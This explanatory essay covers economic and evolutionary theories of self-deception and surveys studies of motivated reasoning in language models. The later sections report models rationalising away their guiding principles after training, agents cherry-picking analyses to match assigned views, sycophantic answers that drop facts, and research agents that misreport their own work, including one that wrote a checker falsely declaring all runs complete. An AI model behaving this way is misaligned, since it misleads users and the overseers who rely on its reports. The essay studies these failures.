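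Suppose a boaster gains 10 points if listeners believe a false boast and loses 20 if they see through it. If listeners see through 40 per cent of conscious lies, the boaster loses 2 points on average by lying. If believing the boast himself cuts that to 20 per cent, he gains 4 on average. Self-deception is therefore worth 6 points more than conscious lying, minus any losses from mistakes that the false belief later causes.

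The theory predicts that people deceive themselves more when they have someone to persuade. In 2019, Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested this by giving people a demanding mental task, then telling half of them that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Before any of these meetings, the researchers privately asked everyone how well they had done, and the half who had been told about the money were more overconfident than the rest. The researchers also gave people unreliable feedback, which made some of them more confident by chance, and these people were more persuasive.

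This is good evidence for both steps of the argument, because the researchers varied the motive in one part and the confidence in the other. It doesn't show that self-deception evolved for this purpose. People preparing to make a case for themselves may simply have thought about what they did well, and could have learned from experience that confidence persuades.

Lamba and Nityananda studied students who predicted their own grades and those of others in their tutorials. Classmates tended to overrate the students who overrated themselves. But the classmates' high opinion could have caused the students' overconfidence, rather than the reverse, since a student whom everyone admires has some reason to be confident.

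Critics of Trivers point out that people are poor at detecting lies. If people saw through only 10 per cent of conscious boasts, and self-deception halved that rate, self-deception would be worth 1.5 instead of 6. Some data also suggest that people trust high self-deceivers less. Trivers's theory is harder to defend because he assumes that self-deceivers still know the truth unconsciously. Mele observes that an unconscious belief might produce telltale signs of its own, so a persuader would do better not to believe the truth at all.

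### The pleasure of looking forward

People might also gain from optimism when nobody is watching. In 2005, the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker proposed that people hold "optimal expectations", the beliefs that maximise their average wellbeing, including the pleasure of looking forward to things.

Suppose a freelancer has a probability p of winning a contract and must decide what share x of next month to keep free for it. Keeping too little time free costs 100(1 − x)² if she wins the contract, and keeping time free costs 100x² if she doesn't. Her expected cost is

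100 × [p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²]

which is lowest when x = p. If she overestimates her chances by b, she keeps p + b free, and her expected cost rises by 100b². Suppose too that looking forward to the contract is worth 20 times the probability she gives it, so the overestimate brings an extra 20b of pleasure.

| Overestimate | Extra pleasure | Cost of worse planning | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
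| 10 points | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 points | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 30 points | 6 | 9 | −3 |

An accurate belief gives her the best available plan, and small changes to that plan do almost no harm. If she overestimates by b points, the pleasure is sb and the harm is kb², where s and k are positive constants, so a small overestimate always leaves her better off. The best overestimate is s/(2k), which is 10 points here.

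The theory predicts more optimism where people spend a long time looking forward to something and can do little about it. That prediction fits Byrnes's observation that people are more accurate about umbrellas than about politics.

But the calculation leaves out disappointment. If the extra hope made a rejection hurt more, enough on average to cancel the extra pleasure, the freelancer would do best with an accurate belief. Brunnermeier and Parker also don't explain how a mind arrives at these beliefs. A freelancer who knew she had added 10 points would subtract them. She also couldn't get the extra pleasure by choosing what evidence to look at and then updating correctly, because a Bayesian's expected confidence after seeing the evidence is the same as her confidence before.

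### Confidence and effort

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, also economists, suggested in 2002 that people need confidence to make themselves work. Suppose a student will fail her exam unless she revises tonight, and she weighs the effort of revising at 3. Passing is worth 10, but tonight she will count this future benefit as only 5. Her tutor has written to warn the weaker half of the class. Warned students who revise have a 50 per cent chance of passing, and the others have a 90 per cent chance if they revise.

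This morning, a student who has received a warning letter wants to revise, since 0.5 × 10 is more than 3. Tonight she will give up, since 0.5 × 5 is only 2.5. But if she loses the letter and forgets about it, she will think her chance is 90 per cent, value revising at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and get to work.

The trick can work even if she knows that she always forgets such letters. She then has to disregard the fact that she remembers no warning, and estimate her chance at 70 per cent, the class average. That makes revising worth 3.5 to her tonight, which is still enough for her to do it. But if the tutor warned four students in five, the average would be 58 per cent, and revising would be worth only 2.9. Even students who had received no warning would then give up, because they couldn't trust their memory of not being warned.

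If this theory is right, people should deceive themselves mostly about tasks that take willpower, and less when something else keeps them working, such as a deadline or a study partner. The student is like the smoker who avoids a health report, except that she has already read the bad news and has to forget it. Overconfidence can also be harmful. If the student's real chance were 20 per cent, revising would be worth only 2, and overconfidence would lead her to spend an evening on work that wasn't worth the effort.

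### Snakes and sticks

Some false beliefs are unpleasant and discouraging. A jealous husband may convince himself that his faithful wife is having an affair, or an anxious person may become sure that they have left the stove on. Philosophers call this twisted self-deception. Brunnermeier and Parker's theory has trouble explaining it, but it makes sense if people are guarding against the worse mistake. The husband may dread being made a fool of more than being unfair to his wife.

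Error management theory, which the psychologists Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle have developed, applies similar reasoning to evolution. Suppose you see a curved shape in the grass, and the probability that it is a snake is p. Jumping away from a stick does 1 unit of harm, while failing to jump away from a snake does 100. Jumping minimises expected harm whenever 100p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above about 1 per cent. This policy is right even though almost all your jumps may be mistakes.

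This response is biased, but it doesn't require a biased belief. You could correctly believe that there is a 5 per cent chance of a snake and still jump. Someone who exaggerated the chance to 60 per cent, and jumped only when a snake was more likely than not, would also jump. But the exaggerated belief can lead to a mistake when it guides another decision. For example, a zoologist who has jumped to a safe distance might consider searching the grass. If searching lowers her payoff by 2 and finding a snake raises it by 10, she should search only if the probability of a snake is above 20 per cent. She would go home if she held the accurate belief, but the exaggerated one would lead her to make a search that isn't worthwhile.

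The same objection applies to Dominic Johnson and James Fowler's theory that overconfidence helps people win resources. They argue that people who overrate their strength will claim things that stronger but more cautious rivals leave to them. Overconfidence is an advantage if people claim only what they think they could win in a fight. But someone who knew their own strength and how often rivals back down could make the same claims without overrating themselves. When one kind of mistake does more harm than another, false beliefs are an advantage only if something prevents the mind from adjusting its decisions directly.

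### Belief as a wager

According to error management theory, people inherit biases that evolved because some mistakes did more harm than others. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, proposes that each person's brain compares the harms for itself. Blaise Pascal argued that people deciding whether to believe in God should consider the rewards of belief as well as the probability that God exists. Rigoli suggests that people unconsciously do the same with all sorts of beliefs.

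His model has two stages. The brain first uses Bayes's rule to calculate how likely each hypothesis is. It then calculates the expected value of accepting each one, and the one with the highest value becomes the person's conscious belief. For example, suppose the first stage gives a 20 per cent chance that the climate is changing dramatically. If accepting this is worth 10 when it is true and 2 when it is false, the expected value is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. If rejecting it is worth only 2, the person will consciously believe it even though the first stage found it unlikely. In the model, their confidence is the difference between the two values, 1.6.

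The model can also explain why people cling to a view they have already expressed. Suppose being right is worth 5 and being wrong is worth 2, and new evidence lowers the probability of the view to 40 per cent. Keeping the view is worth 3.2 and dropping it is worth 3.8, so a person with no stake in it would drop it. Someone who would lose face by changing their mind might get an extra 1 for keeping the view, which makes keeping it worth 4.2, so they keep it. If being right were worth 15 instead of 5, the same person would change their mind, because keeping the view would be worth 8.2, including the extra 1, and dropping it would be worth 9.8.

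Unlike most theories of motivated reasoning, Rigoli's doesn't predict that people will generally believe what they want to be true. In this theory, the motivation to hold a belief depends only on the consequences of holding it. If good weather would make you happy whatever you had believed about it, that happiness adds the same amount to the value of each belief, so it doesn't favour any of them. The theory fits the mixed evidence on wishful thinking and allows for twisted self-deception, in which people believe something they want to be false.

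Part of Rigoli's evidence is an experiment by Harris and colleagues about a child who often picked and ate apples from an orchard against his father's orders. Some of the apples were deadly, and participants estimated the chance that the child would pick one of these. They gave higher estimates when the father could respond to their judgement by building a fence than when he could do nothing. Rigoli takes this to show that the consequences of being wrong change what people believe. But when the father could build a fence, the estimate also served as a warning, so participants could have exaggerated it to protect the child without believing it. Error management would predict this result for a biased response.

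The model's measure of confidence is also odd, because doubling every value would double the person's confidence with no change in the evidence. Rigoli concedes that the model is flexible enough to look partly like a story made to fit the facts, although it makes some risky predictions. For example, it predicts that people will move away from a view when someone they dislike expresses it, even if they previously agreed with it.

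### Learning more from being right

A biased belief can also protect a learner from errors in its own decisions. In computer simulations, Germain Lefebvre, Christopher Summerfield and Rafal Bogacz (2022) found that learners often earned more reward when they learned more from outcomes that confirmed their choices than from outcomes that contradicted them.

Suppose option A pays 1 with probability 0.6 and option B pays 1 with probability 0.4. After each choice, the learner sees what both options would have paid and moves its estimate of each a small step towards the result. An unbiased learner's estimates settle around 0.6 and 0.4. But each time it compares the options, it adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the difference, so it picks A only 75 per cent of the time and earns an average of 0.55 per choice.

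A biased learner takes steps three times as large after a win for the option it chose or a loss for the one it rejected. If it always chose A, its estimate Q of A would settle where the upward and downward steps balance:

0.6 × 3 × (1 − Q) = 0.4 × 1 × Q

This gives Q = 0.82 for A, and the same reasoning gives 0.18 for B. Both estimates are wrong, but they are so far apart that noise rarely makes the biased learner pick B. It chooses A about 98 per cent of the time and earns almost 0.60.

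Without the noise, the bias can only do harm in this example. The unbiased learner would settle on A and always choose it. But if early bad luck led the biased learner to settle on B, its estimates would be 0.67 for B and 0.33 for A. It would stay with B and earn 0.40, despite seeing everything that A would have paid. It would get stuck in the same way if it settled on A and the two options then swapped payoffs. With some noise, the learner would escape, because it would occasionally pick the other option and start giving that option's wins more weight.

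This explanation can apply even when people have no one to persuade and get no pleasure from the belief. It predicts that people will favour their own choices even when they have no other reason to like them, which fits the biased learning that Palminteri and colleagues found in simple reward tasks. It is less useful for explaining why someone would deceive themselves about an affair.

### One more turn

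According to all these theories, the bias is useful in some way, but it may just be a harmful by-product of something else. In *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, Wentworth accepts that the social theory fits some cases. Suppose he promised to collect his partner at six but stayed two more hours in an interesting conversation. If he can convince himself that this was reasonable, he will find it easier to convince his partner.

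The social theory is worse at explaining why someone makes excuses to keep playing a computer game past bedtime, since nobody else needs persuading. It also doesn't easily explain why people make excuses when an apology would serve them better, since their self-deception then makes a worse impression on others than the truth would.

The game is just as hard to explain with Bénabou and Tirole's theory. Their student forgets bad news so that her impulsive evening self will do what her morning self wanted, while the player's excuse helps the impulsive self get its way. Brunnermeier and Parker's theory fits a little better, since losing half an hour of sleep may do little harm and an untroubled evening is pleasant. But on their theory the excuse should stop working as the night goes on and each further turn does more harm.

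Defenders of a social theory could say that the habit evolved because it usually helped, even though it doesn't help in these cases. Wentworth anticipates this reply and objects that nobody would have predicted such cases from the theory. One of his readers suggests that people can show their power by getting others to go along with an obvious lie, which might explain some refusals to apologise. Another sees a private benefit, which is that a little unjustified confidence helps people choose between two almost equally good options and stick with their choice. This reader reports spending more time unable to decide as a result of refusing to reason this way.

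If the bias is harmful, we need to know why evolution hasn't removed it. Wentworth answers that human minds are recent and unfinished. Our ancestors presumably began their rapid advance as soon as they were barely clever enough, so we shouldn't expect their minds to be free of faults. People also still differ greatly in intelligence, in ways that probably affected survival, which suggests that selection is incomplete. These arguments weaken the assumption that every mental habit must be useful, but they could account for almost any fault, so they don't explain why people have this one. To explain this bias, Wentworth relies on his account of a short-range planner working against a long-range one.

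Byrnes's account, in which people learn to avoid unpleasant thoughts, doesn't depend on the bias being recent. It also covers both of Wentworth's awkward cases, since going to bed and admitting fault are unpleasant to think about.

The philosopher Eric Funkhouser takes a middle position. He thinks the mental machinery behind self-deception evolved for other purposes, but that deceiving oneself about certain things may still be adaptive. That seems the best fit to the evidence so far. Schwardmann and van der Weele's experiment shows that people become overconfident when it pays, and the solitary excuses suggest that they also deceive themselves when it doesn't. (Wentworth warns, half in jest, that "motivated reasoning is useful" is exactly the conclusion that a motivated reasoner would like to reach.)

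### Which explanations would apply to a machine?

Trivers's explanation depends on an audience that can detect lies. A delivery robot that reports to its owner by text message gives no physical signs of lying, such as sweating, so it could lie about where a parcel is while keeping its own estimate accurate. But if the owner could read the robot's internal estimates and rewarded it for reassuring ones, the robot would have an incentive to make the estimates themselves false.

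The pleasure of anticipation would matter only to a machine whose utility depended on its own beliefs. A machine would need Bénabou and Tirole's kind of confidence only if its preferences changed over time, as the student's do between morning and evening. Designers can avoid building in either feature. Rigoli defines beliefs as conscious states, which would exclude most machines, but his calculation doesn't depend on consciousness. A system could make the same trade between truth and convenience if it had to commit to one answer and earned rewards for the answer itself.

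Unequal costs carry over more easily, because ordinary training can turn them into false estimates. Suppose engineers train a network to estimate the chance of ice, using a standard logarithmic penalty, but count missed ice four times as heavily as a false alarm. When the true chance is 20 per cent, the network will do best by reporting

(4 × 0.2) / (4 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 50%

The robot will be suitably careful on the roads, but its estimate will mislead anyone who uses it for another purpose, such as deciding how much grit to buy. The engineers can avoid this by training the estimate without the extra weight and considering the consequences only when the robot chooses a route.

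Giving more weight to outcomes that confirm its choices could help any learner whose choices are noisy. An engineer would usually do better to reduce the noise, but a brain may not be able to do that.

According to the by-product theories, self-deception can arise even if false beliefs bring no benefit. Wentworth's theory would apply to a machine in which a short-sighted planner feeds suggestions to a far-sighted one. Byrnes's would apply more widely, to any machine that learns which thoughts to pursue from how good they seem. Such a machine could learn to avoid unwelcome thoughts even if it worked alone, never had to persuade anyone and was harmed by every mistake.

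## Do language models argue themselves into convenient conclusions?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They are a natural place to look for the habit that Byrnes describes, because training can reward them for the conclusions their own arguments reach.

Suppose a café owner asks such a model whether a new menu has raised sales, and clearly hopes that it has. The model can look up the sales records with software tools. If it looked only at the busiest weeks, that would be selective sampling. It could also find a bad week and leave it out of its answer, which need not affect what it believes. Or it could mention the bad week but attribute it to rain, without checking whether sunshine explains the good weeks. That would be biased updating if it left the model more confident than the records warrant.

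It is less clear what would count as the model's own wish. Training may have made some answers more frequent, the instructions may give the model a character with opinions, and the user may seem to want agreement. Researchers have tested each influence.

### Trained one way, instructed another

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small language model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, on five tasks. In one task, they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, such as one for instructions on robbing a bank. In the other four, the model had to recommend one of two options. They rewarded it for always favouring the safe option in one task, the risky option in another, the immediate payoff in a third and the larger delayed payoff in the fourth. The rewards didn't depend on how well the model reasoned.

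At each stage of training, they also gave the model new questions and a "constitution", a list of principles that called for the opposite behaviour. As training went on, the model followed the constitution less often and distorted its principles more. For example, one copy had learned to prefer immediate payoffs. Its constitution told it to seek the greatest long-term benefit, but it chose the immediate payoff, arguing that it might not need the other one in a year. Another copy argued that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry and their anger would lead to social change.

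A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, graded the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). To check the grades, one of the researchers graded 50 responses from one task. The two grades matched exactly on 27 responses and were within one point on 46. The average grade rose during training on all five tasks.

The most telling result is that each copy of the model found reasons to recommend the kind of option it had learned to recommend, safe or risky, even under a constitution that favoured the other kind. If the model were merely bad at applying principles, we would not expect its errors to match the direction of its training.

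The set-up encouraged excuses, though. In the four tasks with two options, the model had to say which answer it thought was right before it worked through the constitution, so it had already committed itself. Without this step, the copies obeyed more often, but on most tasks they still obeyed less as training went on. The grader also had access to what the constitution required, so it may have marked some reasoning as motivated only because it led to disobedience. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, on one small model, with tasks that it could probably have answered without reasoning. They also found that motivated reasoning can mislead a small model that checks the answers.

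### Was the answer settled in advance?

If a model chooses its answer before it starts to reason, its internal activity might show this. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for such signs in three small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They asked each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. For example, if a model answers A without a hint but B when a note says that an expert favours B, they call the second response motivated. If the model would have answered B without the note, they call the response aligned. The two can be hard to tell apart from the written reasoning, which often doesn't mention the hint.

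They trained probes on the model's internal activity to distinguish motivated from aligned responses, and compared them with another language model, GPT-5-nano, that read the full text. At the end of the reasoning, the probes did better than GPT-5-nano, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a small one for Llama. Before the reasoning began, the probes already did about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading all of it.

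In a harder test, the probes had to distinguish responses that would be motivated from all others, including those in which the model would resist the hint. Averaged over hints or sets of questions, they scored between 65 and 82 per cent. This score is the chance that a probe ranks a random motivated case above a random case of another kind, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model may commit to an answer early and then justify it. But the probes could also be detecting uncertainty. A model that only slightly prefers A may be easy to sway towards B, and a probe could pick this up before the model has settled on B. Mirtaheri and Belkin don't yet know which features the probes use, or whether those features cause the motivated answers. Their results suggest that the outcome is partly predictable in advance, but don't show that the reasoning makes no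 difference.

Another probe predicted which option the hint had named. For Qwen on one set of questions, its accuracy was 99 per cent at the start of the reasoning, close to the 25 per cent expected by chance in the middle, and 95 per cent near the end. The model seems to return to the hint as it approaches its answer. But at the end of the reasoning, probes could often identify the hinted option even when the model had rejected it, so a model can keep track of a hint without following it.

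Following an expert can also be reasonable. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 40 per cent, B 30 per cent, and C and D 15 per cent each. An expert who is right 70 per cent of the time, and otherwise equally likely to name any wrong option, says B. The probability of B should then be

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.1) = 75%

When the hint comes from an expert, the model should switch its answer, and its only fault would be leaving the expert out of its explanation. This defence works less well for the hint that changed the most answers, in which the researchers inserted B into the conversation as if the model had already chosen it. An unexplained earlier answer is weak evidence, so the models were probably doing more than weighing how reliable each hint was.

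### Two analysts and one dataset

A model can also take on a point of view from its instructions. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents opposing opinions and the same data. One of their four questions was how immigration affects public support for the welfare state. They wrote each agent's belief into its instructions as a short paragraph and told it to analyse the data rigorously. The agent then fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and picked one of the hundred results to report.

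The agents' findings tended to match their assigned opinions. Each agent estimated how much support for welfare changes when the immigrant share rises by one point, and the two sides' estimates differed by 2 percentage points on average. Human researchers with opposing views had differed by 2.8 points when they analysed the same survey. When Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare, the two sides still differed by 0.8 points.

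The agents' records of each step show where the gap came from. In the first round, the two sides got almost the same results. The results diverged as each agent used its earlier ones to decide what to try next. The agents then widened the gap by choosing to report results that suited their opinions better than their last-round average.

The logs also contain a clear case of uneven weighing. Two agents with opposing opinions found nearly identical negative estimates. The agent that opposed immigration took its estimate as a sign that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the agent that favoured immigration blamed differences between countries and set out to adjust for them. This is much like the people who retested their saliva mainly when the first result was bad. Adjusting for differences between countries is respectable, and a reviewer who saw only the final report would have little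 reason to object. An AI reviewer found no major errors in 137 of the 160 reports, and the differences between the two sides come from those 137 alone.

However, these agents were assigned a belief, which is different from a wish, and an honest analyst with a strong prior would also be suspicious of a surprising result. Still, no prior justifies picking a favourable result from a hundred and reporting it as if it were the only one.

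In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) tested the effects of expectations and aims separately. They told some agents that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible, and told others to look for analyses that supported it. Expectations had a modest effect, and the instruction to look for support had a much larger one. Across three datasets, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher among agents given the strongest such instruction than among those told the hypothesis was implausible. But the agents given that instruction may simply have been obeying it. An AI auditor rejected more than half of their analyses, compared with less than a quarter of those from agents without such instructions.

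It isn't clear why opinions alone had more effect in the first study. It may be because its agents had ten rounds to act on them, since the two sides barely differed after the first round.

Without an assigned identity, models don't reliably reason about politics as people do. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated four political experiments with ten models, including the one on party loyalty and an energy law. Of 22 comparisons between a model's average answers and people's across an experiment's conditions, only three showed a statistically significant correlation, and none was strong. The cues that sway people did not have the same effect on the models, though many models refused to answer too often for a fair comparison, and a model can be biased in a different way from people. Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in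 *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, likewise found that models generally didn't endorse messages that used persuasion techniques, but that giving a model left-wing or right-wing views made its endorsements more polarised.

### Agreeing with the user

A model may also adjust its answer to suit the person asking, which researchers call sycophancy. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to comment on short news items that contained facts supporting both the left and the right. Some prompts described the user's political group, some included an opinion from the user, and some did both. Three AI judges then rated each response from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

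All 13 models shifted towards the politics they could infer from the user's group, even when the user had expressed no opinion. Most also shifted towards a stated opinion, but the models that responded most to one cue tended to respond least to the other. Llama 3.3 70B moved across 10.3 points of the scale in response to opinions and only 4.6 in response to group labels. Kimi K2.5 moved across 15.8 points in response to labels but leaned slightly away from stated opinions, so a test that used only opinions would miss most of Kimi K2.5's sycophancy.

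The judges also recorded whether a response left out one side's facts. This happened in 9 per cent of responses when the model had no information about the user, 28 per cent when it had the user's opinion, and 39 per cent when it also had the user's group. The news item was the same each time, so the model always had the facts it left out. This is good evidence that information about the user affects which facts a model mentions, although the judges' scores agreed only moderately with human ratings.

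This is weak evidence about what the models believe. The models had instructions to provide an analysis for this particular user, and they may have taken that as a request to tailor it. In a further experiment with five models, Fu and colleagues gave each model a political identity of its own. This changed its starting point on the scale but had almost no effect on how far users could move it. We would expect a model defending a conviction to resist users who disagreed with it more than users who agreed.

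### When the results disagree

A research agent may have to give up a hypothesis that it has spent hours on. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied this in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific fields, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. They analysed the written reasoning from a sample of runs. In 68 per cent of the sample, the agent gathered a piece of evidence and then carried on without using it. In only 26 per cent did it revise a belief because evidence had refuted it. (The other 74 per cent includes runs in which nothing may have needed revising, so this is not the rate at which agents ignore refutations.)

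Ríos-García and colleagues found that agents ignored evidence in 82 per cent of runs on routine tasks, such as setting up a simulation, and in 60 per cent of runs that required them to form and test hypotheses. If agents ignored evidence to protect their hypotheses, we would expect the second figure to be higher, so this looks more like carelessness than wishful thinking.

Newer models have similar problems. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked nine agents to carry out 15 research projects each, using directions and standards set by scientists who had worked on the original research. Of the 135 resulting papers, 85 contained numbers that contradicted the agent's own records, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. In 58 of the 64 projects that the researchers examined closely, the agent had treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement,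 or had accepted a result despite evidence against it.

In one project, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of the program meant to run them. It then wrote a checker that used the same incomplete list, and the checker reported that all 41 runs were complete. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly recognised that its method had missed its targets, but it lacked persistence and wrote up the shortfall instead of returning to the method. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes similar behaviour. When evidence went against their hypotheses, agents made small changes but did not rethink their approach.

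Some models failed more often than others. GPT-6 Astra passed every integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents had no paper that passed them all. But Astra was also the judge, including for its own papers.

Agents can also hold on to a hypothesis by using tests that are too weak to refute it. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes an agent that had to state how probable it thought each hypothesis was before and after testing. The paper gives two possible reasons why evidence did not overturn the hypotheses the agent favoured. The agent may have favoured only good hypotheses, or its tests may not have been severe enough.

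A game devised by the psychologist Peter Wason makes it easier to tell, because the experimenter knows the answer. The player is told that the sequence 2, 4, 6 fits a hidden rule, and can test other sequences to work out the rule. Someone who suspects "increasing even numbers" might try 8, 10, 12 and learn that it fits. But if the rule is "any increasing numbers", every sequence that fits the player's guess also fits the rule, so the player can only discover the mistake by trying a sequence that doesn't fit the guess, such as 1, 2, 3.

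*FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) tested language models on games of this kind and found that the more a model relied on testing sequences that fitted its guess, the less likely it was to discover the rule. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) points out that such tests can refute a guess that is broader than the true rule, so they are not always a mistake. Where they do fail, wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation, because the player's task is to find the rule and nothing in the game makes one rule more desirable than another.

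### Bias, pretence, imitation or error?

Plain error can explain much of what research agents do wrong, including the unused evidence in routine tasks and the one-sided tests in Wason's game. But it can't explain mistakes that reverse when the goal or opinion does, as they did with the safe and risky options and with the agents that had opposing views on immigration.

Those agents may have been imitating people. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of one-sided arguments, so a model playing someone with strong views on immigration may argue as that person would. The weak results from models without an assigned identity fit this explanation. But Howe and Carroll gave their model no character to play. Its conclusions came from training, and it could at most have learned from human writing how to rationalise them.

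It is unclear whether the models believed their own arguments. The responses that left out one side's facts suggest that a model can distort its report while still having access to all the facts. The probes also suggest this, since they detected an influence of the hint that the written reasoning did not reveal. But that influence doesn't show which answer the model believed, because a model could be swayed by the hint, fail to mention it, and still be sincere about its answer. Howe and Carroll make a similar distinction when they argue that a chain of thought can be an honest record of biased reasoning.

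None of these experiments measured a model's beliefs separately from what it wrote, so the evidence for distorted belief is weaker than the evidence for distorted argument. To help separate the two, we could ask both the copy that learned to recommend risky options and the copy trained on safe options to predict the average winnings of a stranger who always takes the risk. If the first copy's predictions were too high and the second's were too low, training would have distorted their estimates as well as their advice. If both copies predicted accurately, training would have distorted their advice but not their estimates.

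The difference may not last in agents that work for many hours from their own notes. Claude Fable 5 kept relying on its faulty checker in later reviews, so its later work depended on a mistake in one file. An agent that wrote a one-sided summary could be misled in the same way by rereading it, even if the agent's beliefs were accurate when it wrote the summary.
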